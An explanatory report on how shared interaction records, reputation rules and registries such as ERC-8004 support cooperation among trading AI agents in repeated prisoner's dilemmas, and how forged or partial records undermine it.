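# Cooperation among AI agents through shared interaction records, and what forged or partial records do to it

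## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the interaction record

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction, and some of them now trade with one another. For example, one agent may hire another, run by a different company, to translate a batch of documents. The two have never dealt with each other before and may never do so again. The seller could send back gibberish, or the buyer could find an excuse not to pay, and no court will hear a dispute over a few cents. Whether such agents deal honestly depends largely on whether those who meet them later can find out what they did, usually through a shared record of past dealings.

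Markets of this kind are new. ERC-8004, a protocol for public registries of agents, opened on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-May, Ethereum and two other blockchains had more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 items of feedback about them. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid description file and at least one service address. So there is still little trade, but registries already exist to help a buyer judge a stranger, as in the translation example.

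### A single trade

Game theorists model a trade like this as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (deliver, pay) or defect (cheat). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses the following payoffs, called the "standard payoffs" from here on.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
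| **Agent cooperates** | agent 2, partner 2 | agent 0, partner 3 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 3, partner 0 | agent 1, partner 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it gives the agent a higher payoff (here, by exactly 1) whatever the partner does. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two agents that each maximize their own payoff will both defect and get 1 each, even though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

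In the table, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 unit and raises its partner's by 2. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise. Tewolde and colleagues note that defection remains dominant after any amount of non-binding talk. For an agent to have a reason to cooperate, defecting to gain 1 unit now must reduce its later payoff.

### Repeated trade with one partner

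In the repeated game, the same buyer and seller trade each round, and after each round another follows with probability δ (delta), the continuation probability. A relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and five at δ = 0.8. The continuation probability also discounts future payoffs. A payoff of 1 due two rounds from now is worth δ² today because the game may end before then. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the economic theory, Wolitzky (2022) instead interprets δ as patience, the factor by which players discount later payoffs. Both interpretations give the same comparisons between strategies.

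The random ending gives each agent a reason to cooperate, because there is always some chance of another round in which its partner could withhold cooperation. If both agents knew that round 10 was the last, each would defect in it, since the partner would have no later round in which to respond. Cooperating in round 9 would then do nothing to secure cooperation in round 10, so both would defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1.

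A strategy for such a game specifies an action for every possible history. The simplest, always-defect, ignores the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous action. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round.

Grim trigger gives the cleanest account of when cooperation can hold. Take two agents that both use it, under the standard payoffs, and let one of them consider cheating. It would get 3 in this round instead of 2, a gain of 1. From the next round on, its partner defects, and the best the cheat can do is defect as well, for 1 per round instead of 2. It loses 1 in every later round that takes place:

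gain now: 3 − 2 = 1

expected loss later: δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

An agent gains nothing by cheating if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means **δ is at least 1/2**. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation earns an expected 10 points and cheating earns 7. At δ = 0.3, cooperation earns about 2.9 and cheating about 3.4.

The threshold of 1/2 is specific to these payoffs. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the general condition, with payoffs rescaled so that mutual defection yields 0, a lone defector gets 1, and each side gets r from mutual cooperation. Two grim-trigger agents can then sustain cooperation if r + δ − 1 ≥ 0. The standard payoffs give r = 1/2, so δ must be at least 1/2. If r is only 0.2, defection is more tempting and δ must be at least 0.8. The lone cooperator's loss does not appear in the condition, because an agent deciding whether to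 cheat a cooperating partner does not risk being the lone cooperator.

The partner would carry out the threat. Once both agents expect permanent defection, an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1, so each does best to keep defecting. Strategies with this property form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching to another plan at any point in the game, including points the players never expected to reach.

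In this game, tit-for-tat deters cheating at the same threshold as grim trigger. An agent that cheats once and then returns to cooperation gains 1 in that round, but gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round, when its partner retaliates. It has no net gain if 2δ is at least 1. An agent that keeps cheating in every later round loses the same amount as it would against grim trigger.

Always-defect is also an equilibrium against itself at every value of δ, so a high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The calculation also assumes that no agent defects by accident. One accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between two grim-trigger agents. It makes two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting, which lowers each agent's average from 2 points a round to 1.5.

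### When the partners change

The derivation also assumed that the cheater meets the same victim again. Suppose instead that the agent is in a market of 1,000, where each round pairs it at random with one of the other 999, and that every agent remembers only how others treated it. Cheating still gains 1, but the cheater meets that victim in only one of every 999 later rounds on average. The expected loss is therefore δ/(1 − δ) divided by 999, or about 0.004 at δ = 0.8. For the loss to match the gain, δ would have to rise to 0.999, which means an expected life of 1,000 rounds.

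Direct reciprocity, where an agent responds to what a partner did to it, fails in the large market. The alternative is indirect reciprocity, where the agent also responds to what the partner did to others. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by whether individuals use only their own experiences or also those of others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the same difference as one between individual memories and a group's collective memories. If the whole market learns of a defection and responds to it, strangers can punish the defector when the victim never gets the chance to.

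*Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* distinguishes two kinds of indirect reciprocity. In downstream reciprocity, an agent that helped someone later receives help from others. In upstream reciprocity, an agent that received help then helps someone else. Shared records support downstream reciprocity because it requires agents to learn how others have behaved, whereas upstream reciprocity depends on an agent's own experience.

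Online marketplaces for people have worked this way for decades. Buyers and sellers on eBay often deal with each other only once and may live thousands of miles apart, and Wolitzky observes that the legal system steps in only in the worst cases. Ratings discourage cheating instead. A buyer who receives shoddy goods leaves a bad rating, other buyers read it, and the seller loses business from people it never cheated.

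### What an interaction record contains

An interaction record is a collection of entries, each showing which agents met and what each of them did. It is shared if agents who took no part in the interaction can read it. The following entry comes from Tewolde and colleagues' sample of the records in their experiments, with words in place of their neutral codes for the two actions.

| Round | Agent | Action | Points | Partner | Action | Points |
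|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agent 10 | defected | 3 | Agent 9 | cooperated | 0 |

The experimenters' software writes this entry after both agents have committed to their moves, so it cannot be false. The agents that meet Agent 10 next can read it. In the main experiments they see the last three rounds, so a partner in round 11 sees the defection in round 8 followed by two rounds of cooperation, and a partner in round 12 no longer sees the defection.

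The entry has no effect until an agent uses a rule to act on it. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyses one of the simplest rules, in which a record is a count of defections and two agents cooperate only if both of their counts are below a cutoff K. Agent 10 has one recorded defection, so its partner in round 11 defects if K = 1. If K = 2, the partner cooperates, provided its own count is also below 2. The cutoff is an example of a response threshold, the number or share of recorded defections at which others start to punish. A reputation is any judgement or score that an agent derives from a record. Other rules need more information than a count, such as what Agent 9 had done earlier, because Agent 10 may have defected to punish a known cheat.

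Records outside the laboratory differ from this one first in who writes them. In ERC-8004, as Xiong and colleagues describe, the client writes the entry. It contains the rated agent's identity, the client's address, a score, and two free-form tags for what the score measures, such as uptime or success rate. The client can attach a file with further details, such as proof of payment. Any person or program can read the entry. The registry rejects ratings that an agent's owner or operators submit for their own agent. A client can revoke an entry, but this only flags the entry and leaves it in place. Any party can append a reply.

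Such an entry records one side's opinion, whereas the experimental entry records both sides' actions, and little ties the opinion to an actual trade. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments between agents, reports that more than 98% of ERC-8004 feedback has neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task. Raters' own interests can also affect what they report. When buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, a cheated buyer had reason to keep quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. Wolitzky cites strong evidence that sellers retaliated this way in 2006 and 2007, and in 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers.

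An entry in the record, such as the one for round 8, can be missing, deleted or forged. It is missing if nobody wrote it down or if the next partner cannot see it. It is deleted if someone removed it, and Agent 10 can get much the same result by returning under a new name. A forged entry reports something that did not happen. For example, Agent 9 might accuse Agent 10 of cheating after a good delivery, or an accomplice might credit Agent 10 with honest trades that never took place. Missing and deleted entries both leave a partial record, which makes offenders look better than they are and sometimes makes cooperators look less experienced than they are. A forged record can also lead agents to punish partners that cooperated. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation in ERC-8004 at only between 0.25 and 5.5 US cents, depending on the blockchain.

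### What counts as an AI agent

Research on these questions uses "agent" for three different things. The first is a fixed program, which many simulations use, including Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980. The researcher writes a rule such as tit-for-tat, pits it against other rules, and often lets the more successful ones multiply. The second is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which starts without such a rule and shifts, over many rounds, towards the actions that brought it more reward. In single-round dilemmas, learners that each pursue their own reward tend to end up defecting. The third is a language model, which receives the payoffs, the value of δ and the record as text in a prompt and replies with an action, usually without any training on that game. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers must build fixed programs and reinforcement learners for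 one particular set-up, while a language model can play any game that someone can describe to it. That flexibility makes its behaviour harder to predict from theory. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments with shared records, language models tended to cooperate more when δ was lower, although a lower δ weakens the reason to cooperate. A threshold that an economist proves, or that a simulation of fixed programs confirms, may therefore not hold for language models and has to be tested on them.

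## How a shared record lets strangers punish a defector

In the market of 1,000 agents described above, a victim's memory could deter cheating only if agents expected to live for 1,000 rounds. The required lifetime is tied to the number of agents, and the same calculation for a market of any size gives the exact effect of a shared record.

### Private and shared records compared

Suppose a market has an even number of agents, N, and each round pairs them all at random. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, recognise one another by name, and use grim trigger. In the private case, each agent knows only what happened in its own matches, so it applies grim trigger to each partner separately.

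As before, cheating gains 1 at once and costs 1 in each later meeting with the victim, which has a 1/(N − 1) chance of happening in any later round. Everyone else has seen nothing and continues to cooperate with the cheat. Therefore:

expected loss later: δ/(1 − δ) × 1/(N − 1)

Cheating brings no net gain if the loss is at least 1, which requires δ ≥ (N − 1)(1 − δ). This simplifies to **δ ≥ (N − 1)/N**, which is 0.5 for 2 agents, 0.9 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. Equivalently, the expected life must be at least N rounds. Cheating many partners is no more tempting than cheating one, because each additional victim adds the same gain and the same expected loss.

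If every agent reads a shared record before it acts and defects against any partner that has cheated anyone, every later partner punishes the cheat and the factor 1/(N − 1) disappears. The condition is then **δ ≥ 1/2** for any N, the same as for two fixed partners. In a market of 100 with δ = 0.8, an agent that cheats loses about 0.04 points to punishment in expectation with private records and 4 points with a shared one. In Wolitzky's general form of the condition, which also does not depend on N, the gain from cheating must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the loss per round of punishment.

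Punishing a marked agent is in the punishers' own interest, as it is between two grim-trigger agents, because they expect the marked agent to defect. But a punisher's defection must not count as an offence, so the record has to distinguish punishments from offences.

The derivation assumes that entries are true, that they appear before the next round, that a cheat cannot change its name, and that everyone punishes. If a fifth of the market instead cooperated with everybody regardless of the record, a marked agent would defect in every round and get 3 from these partners and 1 from the rest, or 1.4 on average. Its loss per round would fall from 1 to 0.6, and δ would have to be at least 0.625. If half the market cooperated unconditionally, a marked agent would average 2 points, as much as an honest one, and no value of δ would deter cheating.

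### Cooperation with no record

Fear of punishment can deter cheating even when agents cannot recognise their partners and have no record to read. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) are the classic studies of this effect. An agent that suffers a defection starts defecting against everyone. Its next partners then do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the original defector, whom nobody has identified. Economists call this contagious punishment.

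Suppose that, in a group of four agents, A cheats B in round 1. Both A and B then defect in round 2. One time in three they are paired with each other, so C and D, who are also paired, see no defection. Otherwise A and B are paired with C and D, who each suffer a defection, and nobody cooperates from round 3 on. Summing A's expected payoffs shows that A gains nothing by cheating if δ is at least about 0.69. The threshold is 0.75 with names and private records, and 0.5 with a shared record.

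In a larger market the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, then grows more slowly as defectors increasingly meet one another. Defection takes about 9 rounds to reach nearly all of 100 agents and about 13 to reach nearly all of 1,000. The table gives the lowest δ at which an agent gains nothing by cheating. The contagion figures for 10 or more agents are approximate because they are based only on the average course of the spread.

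| Agents | Private records | Contagion, no record | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | about 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | about 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | about 0.93 | 0.5 |

Contagion requires less patience than private grim trigger, even though the agents know less, because agents who had no part in the original dispute help punish the defector. Wolitzky explains that the required expected life grows roughly with the logarithm of N instead of with N itself. Because it still grows, contagion fails for any fixed δ if the market is large enough.

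The first difficulty is that agents may not carry out the punishment. A patient agent that suffers a defection in round 1 may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, since defecting too would hasten the collapse of a market it profits from. In Wolitzky's account, Ellison solves this by making the punishment milder, so that an agent that has seen only cooperation is just indifferent between starting the contagion and continuing to cooperate. Because defecting becomes more attractive as more of the others defect, an agent that has already suffered a defection does better to join in.

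Ellison describes two ways to soften the punishment. In the first, all agents observe a public random draw, and everyone returns to cooperation after certain outcomes. In the second, agents treat the rounds as several interleaved games. With ten such games, a defection in round 3 would affect only rounds 13, 23, 33 and so on.

Mistakes are the other difficulty, because a single accidental defection ends cooperation across the whole market, whereas between two grim-trigger agents it ends cooperation only for that pair. If each of 100 agents errs once in 1,000 rounds, the first accident comes after about 10 rounds on average. Restarts limit the damage by ending each outbreak after a finite time. If outbreaks are also rare, the agents cooperate in almost every round. Ellison concludes that the equilibrium is robust to small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient.

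That holds for a market of fixed size as the error rate falls towards zero, but not if the market grows while the error rate stays the same. With 10,000 agents each erring once in 1,000 rounds, about ten new outbreaks would begin each round.

Agents that always defect do more harm than accidents. Wolitzky reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya, which assumes that each agent has a small, independent chance of being such a defector. If agents are anonymous and the market is large enough, average payoffs in every equilibrium are close to those of universal defection, however patient the agents are.

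Suppose that about 100 of 10,000 agents, give or take 10, are constant defectors. An ordinary agent that defects in every round has the same effect on the market as one more constant defector. The others cannot distinguish 101 from 100, so their behaviour hardly changes. The agent therefore keeps nearly all it gains by defecting, and every ordinary agent can reason this way.

Cooperation also collapses when agents can recognise one another but meet each partner too rarely. An agent sees one partner's action per round, so it needs on the order of N rounds to check on all N agents, and by then any punishment is too distant to matter. Showing each agent the latest actions of a few others picked at random does not help either. However, Wolitzky notes that information about the partner an agent is about to meet can sometimes support cooperation, even in an infinite population.

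Gossip is another remedy. If partners first tell each other what they think of everyone else, agents learn of a defection far faster than they could alone, and cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions.

According to Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), when the noise in observing each player's behaviour is independent, cooperation is impossible if monitoring yields much less information per agent per round than the discount rate, 1 − δ. A shared record that logs everyone's actions avoids this limit because the number of entries grows with the number of agents.

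### Labels that partners can see

In Kandori's alternative to contagion, each agent carries a label that its next partner can see, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. A fixed rule updates the labels after each match. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* proves that a community with such labels can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Such results, called folk theorems, assume that the players are patient enough.

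Two labels can deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone starts as "good", two good agents cooperate, and an agent that cheats a good partner becomes "bad". If either agent in a match is bad, both defect. A permanent bad label is equivalent to the shared-record case above, with the same threshold of 1/2. A temporary label requires only slightly more patience. If it lasts three rounds and defections in those rounds do not count as new offences, the cheat loses δ + δ² + δ³, which equals the gain of 1 from cheating when δ is about 0.54. After an accidental defection, the defector and its next three partners then lose some points, while the rest of the market continues to cooperate. A label lasting one round would deter nobody, because the loss, δ, is always less than 1.

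A label also takes less information to use than to update. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) model partners who see only each other's current record. They class Kandori's labels among records whose updates may depend on both agents' labels and actions. Whoever updates a label must therefore know both agents' labels, while the next partner only has to read the result. Clark and colleagues also point out that if agents know only about their own matches, cooperation fails in any population that is large relative to the agents' patience.

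### Simulations of peer-to-peer networks

Computer scientists met the same problem in file-sharing networks, where users download from strangers and have little reason to upload in return. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) cites a 2000 measurement of one such network, Gnutella, in which about 70% of users shared no files. By 2005 the figure was 85%.

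In *Incentives for Cooperation in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Lai, Feldman and colleagues (2003) simulated several incentive schemes using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one party serves the other and gets nothing back at the time. Schemes that relied on private history, meaning each user's own experience of the others, failed as the population grew. The design and figures below come from a fuller set of simulations that the same four researchers published in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004).

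In each round, every peer (a user's computer) requests one file and receives one request. A peer that serves a request loses 1 point and the requester gains 7, so peers average 6 points per round if everyone serves and 0 if nobody does. A peer whose request goes unanswered cannot tell who ignored it, so the history records services provided and received but not refusals.

At the start, a third of the peers always serve, a third never serve, and a third reciprocate. Reciprocators are more likely to serve a peer that has given a lot relative to what it has taken, and they compare this ratio with their own. Over 1,000 rounds, peers occasionally switch to whichever strategy seems to score best.

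With private history, a population of 60 settled at an average score of 3.7, while a population of 120 fell to 0.5, close to a complete refusal to serve. Each score comes from a single run, but runs across many population sizes showed the same decline. With shared history, where every peer knows about every transaction, cooperation reached the optimum at every size tested.

Even the 60 peers fell short of 6, although the defectors had died out. Suppose A asks B for two files in a row and has meanwhile served only C. B has no record of A's service to C, so it refuses A, even though A has done its share. The paper calls this asymmetry of interest. It doesn't arise in the derivation above, where both partners act in every match. A shared history removes the problem because B can see what A did for C.

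The threshold (N − 1)/N does not explain the failure at 120 either. In the default setting, a peer had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving after each round, so far-sighted peers would have had ample time to punish a defector from memory. But the simulated peers did not look ahead. They copied what had scored well so far, and each had a 5% chance of reconsidering in any round. A defector among 120 peers could probably exploit enough of them to look successful before many had learned to refuse it. A shared record would have helped by letting peers punish the defector earlier and more often.

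Private history worked in large populations when peers could choose whom to ask and favoured those they had already dealt with. Choosing partners stopped helping at higher turnover, because newcomers replaced the old partners too quickly, but shared history sustained cooperation until turnover reached about 10% of the population per round.

BitTorrent, a file-distribution system, uses direct reciprocity successfully. Its conditions roughly suit this approach, since users exchange many pieces of a large file with the same partners. Feldman and Chuang cite measurements showing more cooperation there than in other file-sharing networks, but also experiments in which a free-rider finished downloading as quickly as a contributor. They judge reputation schemes more scalable for large populations with few repeat meetings, though such schemes depend on second-hand reports, which may be false.

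### Why universal defection remains possible

All these thresholds for when an agent has reason to cooperate assume that the others cooperate and punish cheats. Even with a complete and accurate shared record, universal defection remains an equilibrium, as in the two-agent game, because an agent gains nothing from a good record if its partners defect whatever it shows. Heller and Mohlin (2015) find something stronger for agents that observe limited information about a partner's past behaviour. In their model, defection is evolutionarily stable at every level of observability, which means roughly that a small group playing some other strategy cannot spread.

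A larger group can come out ahead of the defectors. Suppose a share x of a large market uses grim trigger with the shared record, and everyone else always defects. All records start blank. In the first round the grim-trigger agents cooperate with everyone, so each scores 1 point less than it would by defecting. From then on they recognise one another and get 2 points whenever they meet, so they average x points per round more than the defectors. They come out ahead if x × δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1. At δ = 0.8 they must make up more than a quarter of the market, and at δ = 0.9 more than a ninth. At δ = 0.5, where the earlier derivation just allows cooperation, they would not come out ahead even if the market had only one defector.

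Game theory offers little guidance on how a market would assemble such a group. Wolitzky mentions the "missing choreographer" problem, which is that nobody directs the players to the good equilibrium. In 2022 he knew of no work on whether this problem gets harder in repeated games as groups grow. In simulations by Feldman and colleagues, reciprocating peers that refused all strangers failed to establish cooperation, even with shared history, unless the starting population included some peers that served everybody.

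## Telling punishment apart from defection in the record

The threshold of 1/2 for a shared record rests on the assumption that readers can tell a punishment from an offence. Suppose instead that they can't, because the record lists only each agent's own actions. A cheats B, and in the next round C, which has read about the cheating, defects against A to punish it. When C then meets D, D sees C's defection in the record but can't tell that it was a punishment. D defects against C, and D's next partner finds a defection under D's name.

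A record like this, which shows only an agent's own actions, is called a first-order record. A higher-order record also shows the standing or past actions of the agent's partners. With a higher-order record, D could see that C defected against a partner in bad standing, which is called a justified defection.

### What punishing costs the punisher

The simplest rule for a first-order record is to cooperate if the partner's last recorded action was cooperation and to defect otherwise. Under the standard payoffs, C gains 1 by defecting against A, whatever A does. In the next round, D defects against C because C's last recorded action was defection, while C cooperates to repair its record, so C gets 0 instead of 2. Punishing A therefore changes C's expected payoff by 1 − 2δ, which is −0.6 at δ = 0.8, so C does better to cooperate with A even when it knows A has cheated.

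A lower δ doesn't help, because at δ = 0.4 C gains 0.2 by punishing A but would gain the same 0.2 by cheating an honest partner. C is willing both to cooperate with honest partners and to punish cheats only at exactly δ = 1/2, where it is indifferent. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II*, credit Rosenthal (1979) with the general result. If agents know only their partner's last action and do not randomise, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium at just one value of the discount factor.

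Even if every agent follows the rule when doing so is against its own interest, the bad record created by an accidental defection never disappears. Each agent repeats its partner's last action, so in effect the two agents in a match swap records, and a bad record moves to a new agent every round. New accidents add more bad records. If each agent defects by accident once in 1,000 rounds, about half of the agents in a large market will have a bad record after 700 rounds.

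### Image scoring

Biologists faced the same problem when they asked how helping strangers could evolve. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a donor that can give a recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Each agent starts life with an image score of 0, which rises by 1 when the agent helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. An agent's strategy is a number k, and it helps any recipient whose score is at least k.

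The simulation had 100 agents, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each agent took part in 2.5 interactions per lifetime on average and left offspring in proportion to its payoff. After 166 generations, every agent used k = 0, the most discriminating of the cooperative strategies. Cooperation spread even though almost no agent met the same partner twice.

The running score reduces C's problem but does not solve it. An agent that has helped twice can refuse A and still have a score of 1, but Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that a discriminator lowers its own score when it refuses low scorers. Their parameters also favored cooperation, since the recipient's benefit from help, b, was ten times the helper's loss, c. In a simplified version with two scores, where everyone's score is known, discriminators can hold out against defectors if a generation lasts more than (b + c)/(b − c) rounds on average. That threshold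 is about 1.2 rounds in their example and 3 with the standard payoffs, where a cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 2.

Longer simulations with occasional mutations never reached a stable state. Discriminators displaced defectors, but once the defectors were gone, agents that helped everybody did as well as discriminators and spread by chance. Defectors then returned to exploit them. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without these unconditional helpers.

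Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that depend partly on the agent's own score. Agents that helped if the recipient's score was high enough or their own was too low cooperated in 70% of interactions. Such an agent can refuse to help a cheat and then rebuild its score by helping the next recipient, whatever that recipient's score. Strategies based only on the agent's own score produced less than 0.1% cooperation, because nobody was punishing anyone.

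### Standing and the leading eight

The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a different remedy in 1986. Under his standing rule, an agent loses good standing only by refusing to help someone who has it, so C can punish A without losing its own. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020) describes later work that favoured this rule. Leimar and Hammerstein found standing much more effective than image scoring in a more complex population structure. Panchanathan and Boyd showed that standing can be evolutionarily stable when agents make errors, but image scoring is not.

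Xia and colleagues compare four rules for judging an agent by what it did and to whom:

| Rule | Cooperated with good partner | Defected against good partner | Cooperated with bad partner | Defected against bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |

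All four rules make A bad for defecting against a good partner, but they differ on C. Image scoring makes C bad for punishing A, and the chain continues to D. Shunning makes C bad for meeting A, whatever C does. Stern judging, which is strict, and simple standing, which is lenient, both leave C good after the punishment, so D cooperates with C and the chain stops. If D defected anyway, D would become bad.

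If C cooperates with A instead of punishing it, C still counts as good under simple standing, the lenient rule, but as bad under stern judging, the strict one. C has reason to punish A under both. Suppose again that δ = 0.8 and that a bad reputation lowers an agent's payoff by 2 points in the next round. Under simple standing, C gains 1 point by defecting against A and loses nothing later. Under stern judging, it gains 2.6 points compared with cooperating, because cooperating would also have given it a bad reputation. Under both rules, defecting against a good partner lowers C's payoff by 0.6 points.

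Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched this space of rules exhaustively, including rules under which the verdict also depends on the acting agent's own standing. According to Xia and colleagues, they found that only eight, now called the leading eight, do much to support indirect reciprocity. Under all eight, an agent that cooperates with a good partner is judged good, even if it was bad before, so an offender can recover. An agent that defects against a good partner is judged bad, but a good agent that defects against a bad one stays good. The rules differ only in the verdict on a good agent that cooperates with a bad one, and on a bad agent that cooperates with or defects against another bad one. Two possible verdicts in each of these three cases make eight rules. They include stern judging and simple standing, but not image scoring or shunning, under which a good agent that defects against a bad one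 is judged bad.

### When a first-order record is enough

These rules need information that many real records lack, so Clark and colleagues work out how much cooperation a first-order record can support alone. In their model, agents live for a random number of rounds in a very large population.

Payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Then g is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, and l is what it gains by defecting against a defector, which is also what it would lose by being the lone cooperator. With the standard payoffs, rescaling subtracts 1 from every number, so a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. This gives g = 1 and l = 1.

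With a first-order record, a defection lowers an agent's future payoff by the same amount, X, whoever the partner was. The agent strictly prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if X is greater than g, and strictly prefers to defect against a defector if X is less than l. Both conditions can hold only if g is less than l.

Their results concern strict equilibria, in which every agent would do strictly worse by departing from its prescribed action, whatever the two records in the match. Most also require the equilibrium to be coordination-proof. This means that no two matched agents could both do better by agreeing on a different pair of actions that neither would then want to abandon. "Full cooperation" means that the share of cooperative actions approaches 100% as agents live longer and recording errors become rarer. The exact conditions are:

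- If g ≥ l, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect.
- If g < l, but g ≥ 1 and l ≤ g + g², the only strict, coordination-proof equilibrium is again for everyone to defect, provided that records contain some errors.
- If g < l, and either g < 1 or l > g + g², strict, coordination-proof equilibria can reach full cooperation.

The next table applies these conditions to the standard payoffs and to three variants, in which mutual cooperation still gives 2 and mutual defection 1.

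| Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | g | l | Cooperation with a first-order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | full |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | none |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | full |

The standard payoffs satisfy g ≥ l. In this case the result requires only strictness, and it holds for any first-order record, however long or accurate. An agent willing to cooperate with a good partner must have X of at least 1, so it has no strict reason to punish a bad partner. If X is above 1, it strictly prefers to cooperate with the bad partner too. Under strictness, each agent therefore either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone, whatever their records. A bad record then does its owner no harm, so X is zero and everyone defects.

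Cutting the lone defector's payoff by 0.1 is enough to reverse this. The result still covers every case in which cooperating takes a fixed amount from an agent's payoff and adds a fixed amount to its partner's, because g then equals l. Clark and colleagues give the exchange of gifts as the leading example. Another is an agent that spends the same computing time on a translation whether or not the client pays.

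When g is less than l, agents can be too patient. A very patient agent cares so much about its record that X exceeds l, so it will not spoil the record by punishing anyone. Clark and colleagues solve this by having agents look only at entries from every Nth round before the current one, much like Ellison's interleaved games. Each entry then matters less often, which brings X back between g and l.

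When g is 1 or more, cooperation also needs some agents, which Clark and colleagues call supercooperators, that at certain points in their lives cooperate even with partners about to defect against them. They reduce the number of new defections in the record, so fewer agents end up with bad records. But a permanent defector earns 1 + g from each supercooperator it meets, so supercooperators' share of the population must stay below 1/(1 + g), or defecting for life would be worthwhile. The condition l > g + g² comes from combining this limit with the minimum share needed to keep the others cooperating.

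All of this assumes that agents can punish only by defecting. If C can decline to trade with A, a first-order record is enough again. Say that declining gives both sides 1 point, while trading with a good partner gives 2. No agent wants to decline a good partner, so readers can safely ignore refusals and penalise only defections. D then has no reason to penalise C for turning A away. Clark and colleagues prove that such an option supports full cooperation. For the equilibrium to be strict, an agent must also do slightly worse by turning up to a trade that its partner declines. A buyer of translations can usually go elsewhere, so this may be the easiest fix for many agent markets. It would not have helped the file-sharing networks described earlier, where refusing a request was the offence.

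### Cooperation among indifferent agents

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, obtains cooperation with first-order records by using an equilibrium that is not strict. Players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so they are willing to do whatever the rule prescribes, including punishing.

Such a rule is easy to build under the standard payoffs. Every agent cooperates with a partner whose last recorded action was cooperation. If that action was defection, the agent cooperates with probability 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 0.375 at δ = 0.8. A defection gains the agent 1 now and lowers the chance that its next partner cooperates by 0.625. That cooperation is worth 2, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 1, which equals the gain. Each defection causes 0.625 further defections on average, so the effects of an accident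 fade. The chain that began with A would contain about 2.7 defections on average instead of running for ever.

Takahashi shows that his equilibrium survives noise in actions and in records, and that it carries over to finite populations. But agents in this equilibrium are indifferent between their actions, so they have no positive reason to follow it. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that it breaks down if looking up a partner's past costs anything at all, because an indifferent agent will not pay to learn which action the rule prescribes. Awaya restores cooperation by adding cheap talk, communication that is free and non-binding.

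Another reason for caution is that information about partners' past play may not improve cooperation by itself. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) report this in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, a laboratory experiment in which paid participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Their estimates suggest that some players always defected.

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models such people as a small fraction of agents who follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. The rest are perfectly patient, and each sees a random sample of its partner's past actions. If g is greater than l, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives under mild conditions, however large the sample. If g is less than l and agents see at least two actions, full cooperation is possible, and essentially one pattern of behaviour supports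 it. Agents cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and sometimes defect if they see exactly one.

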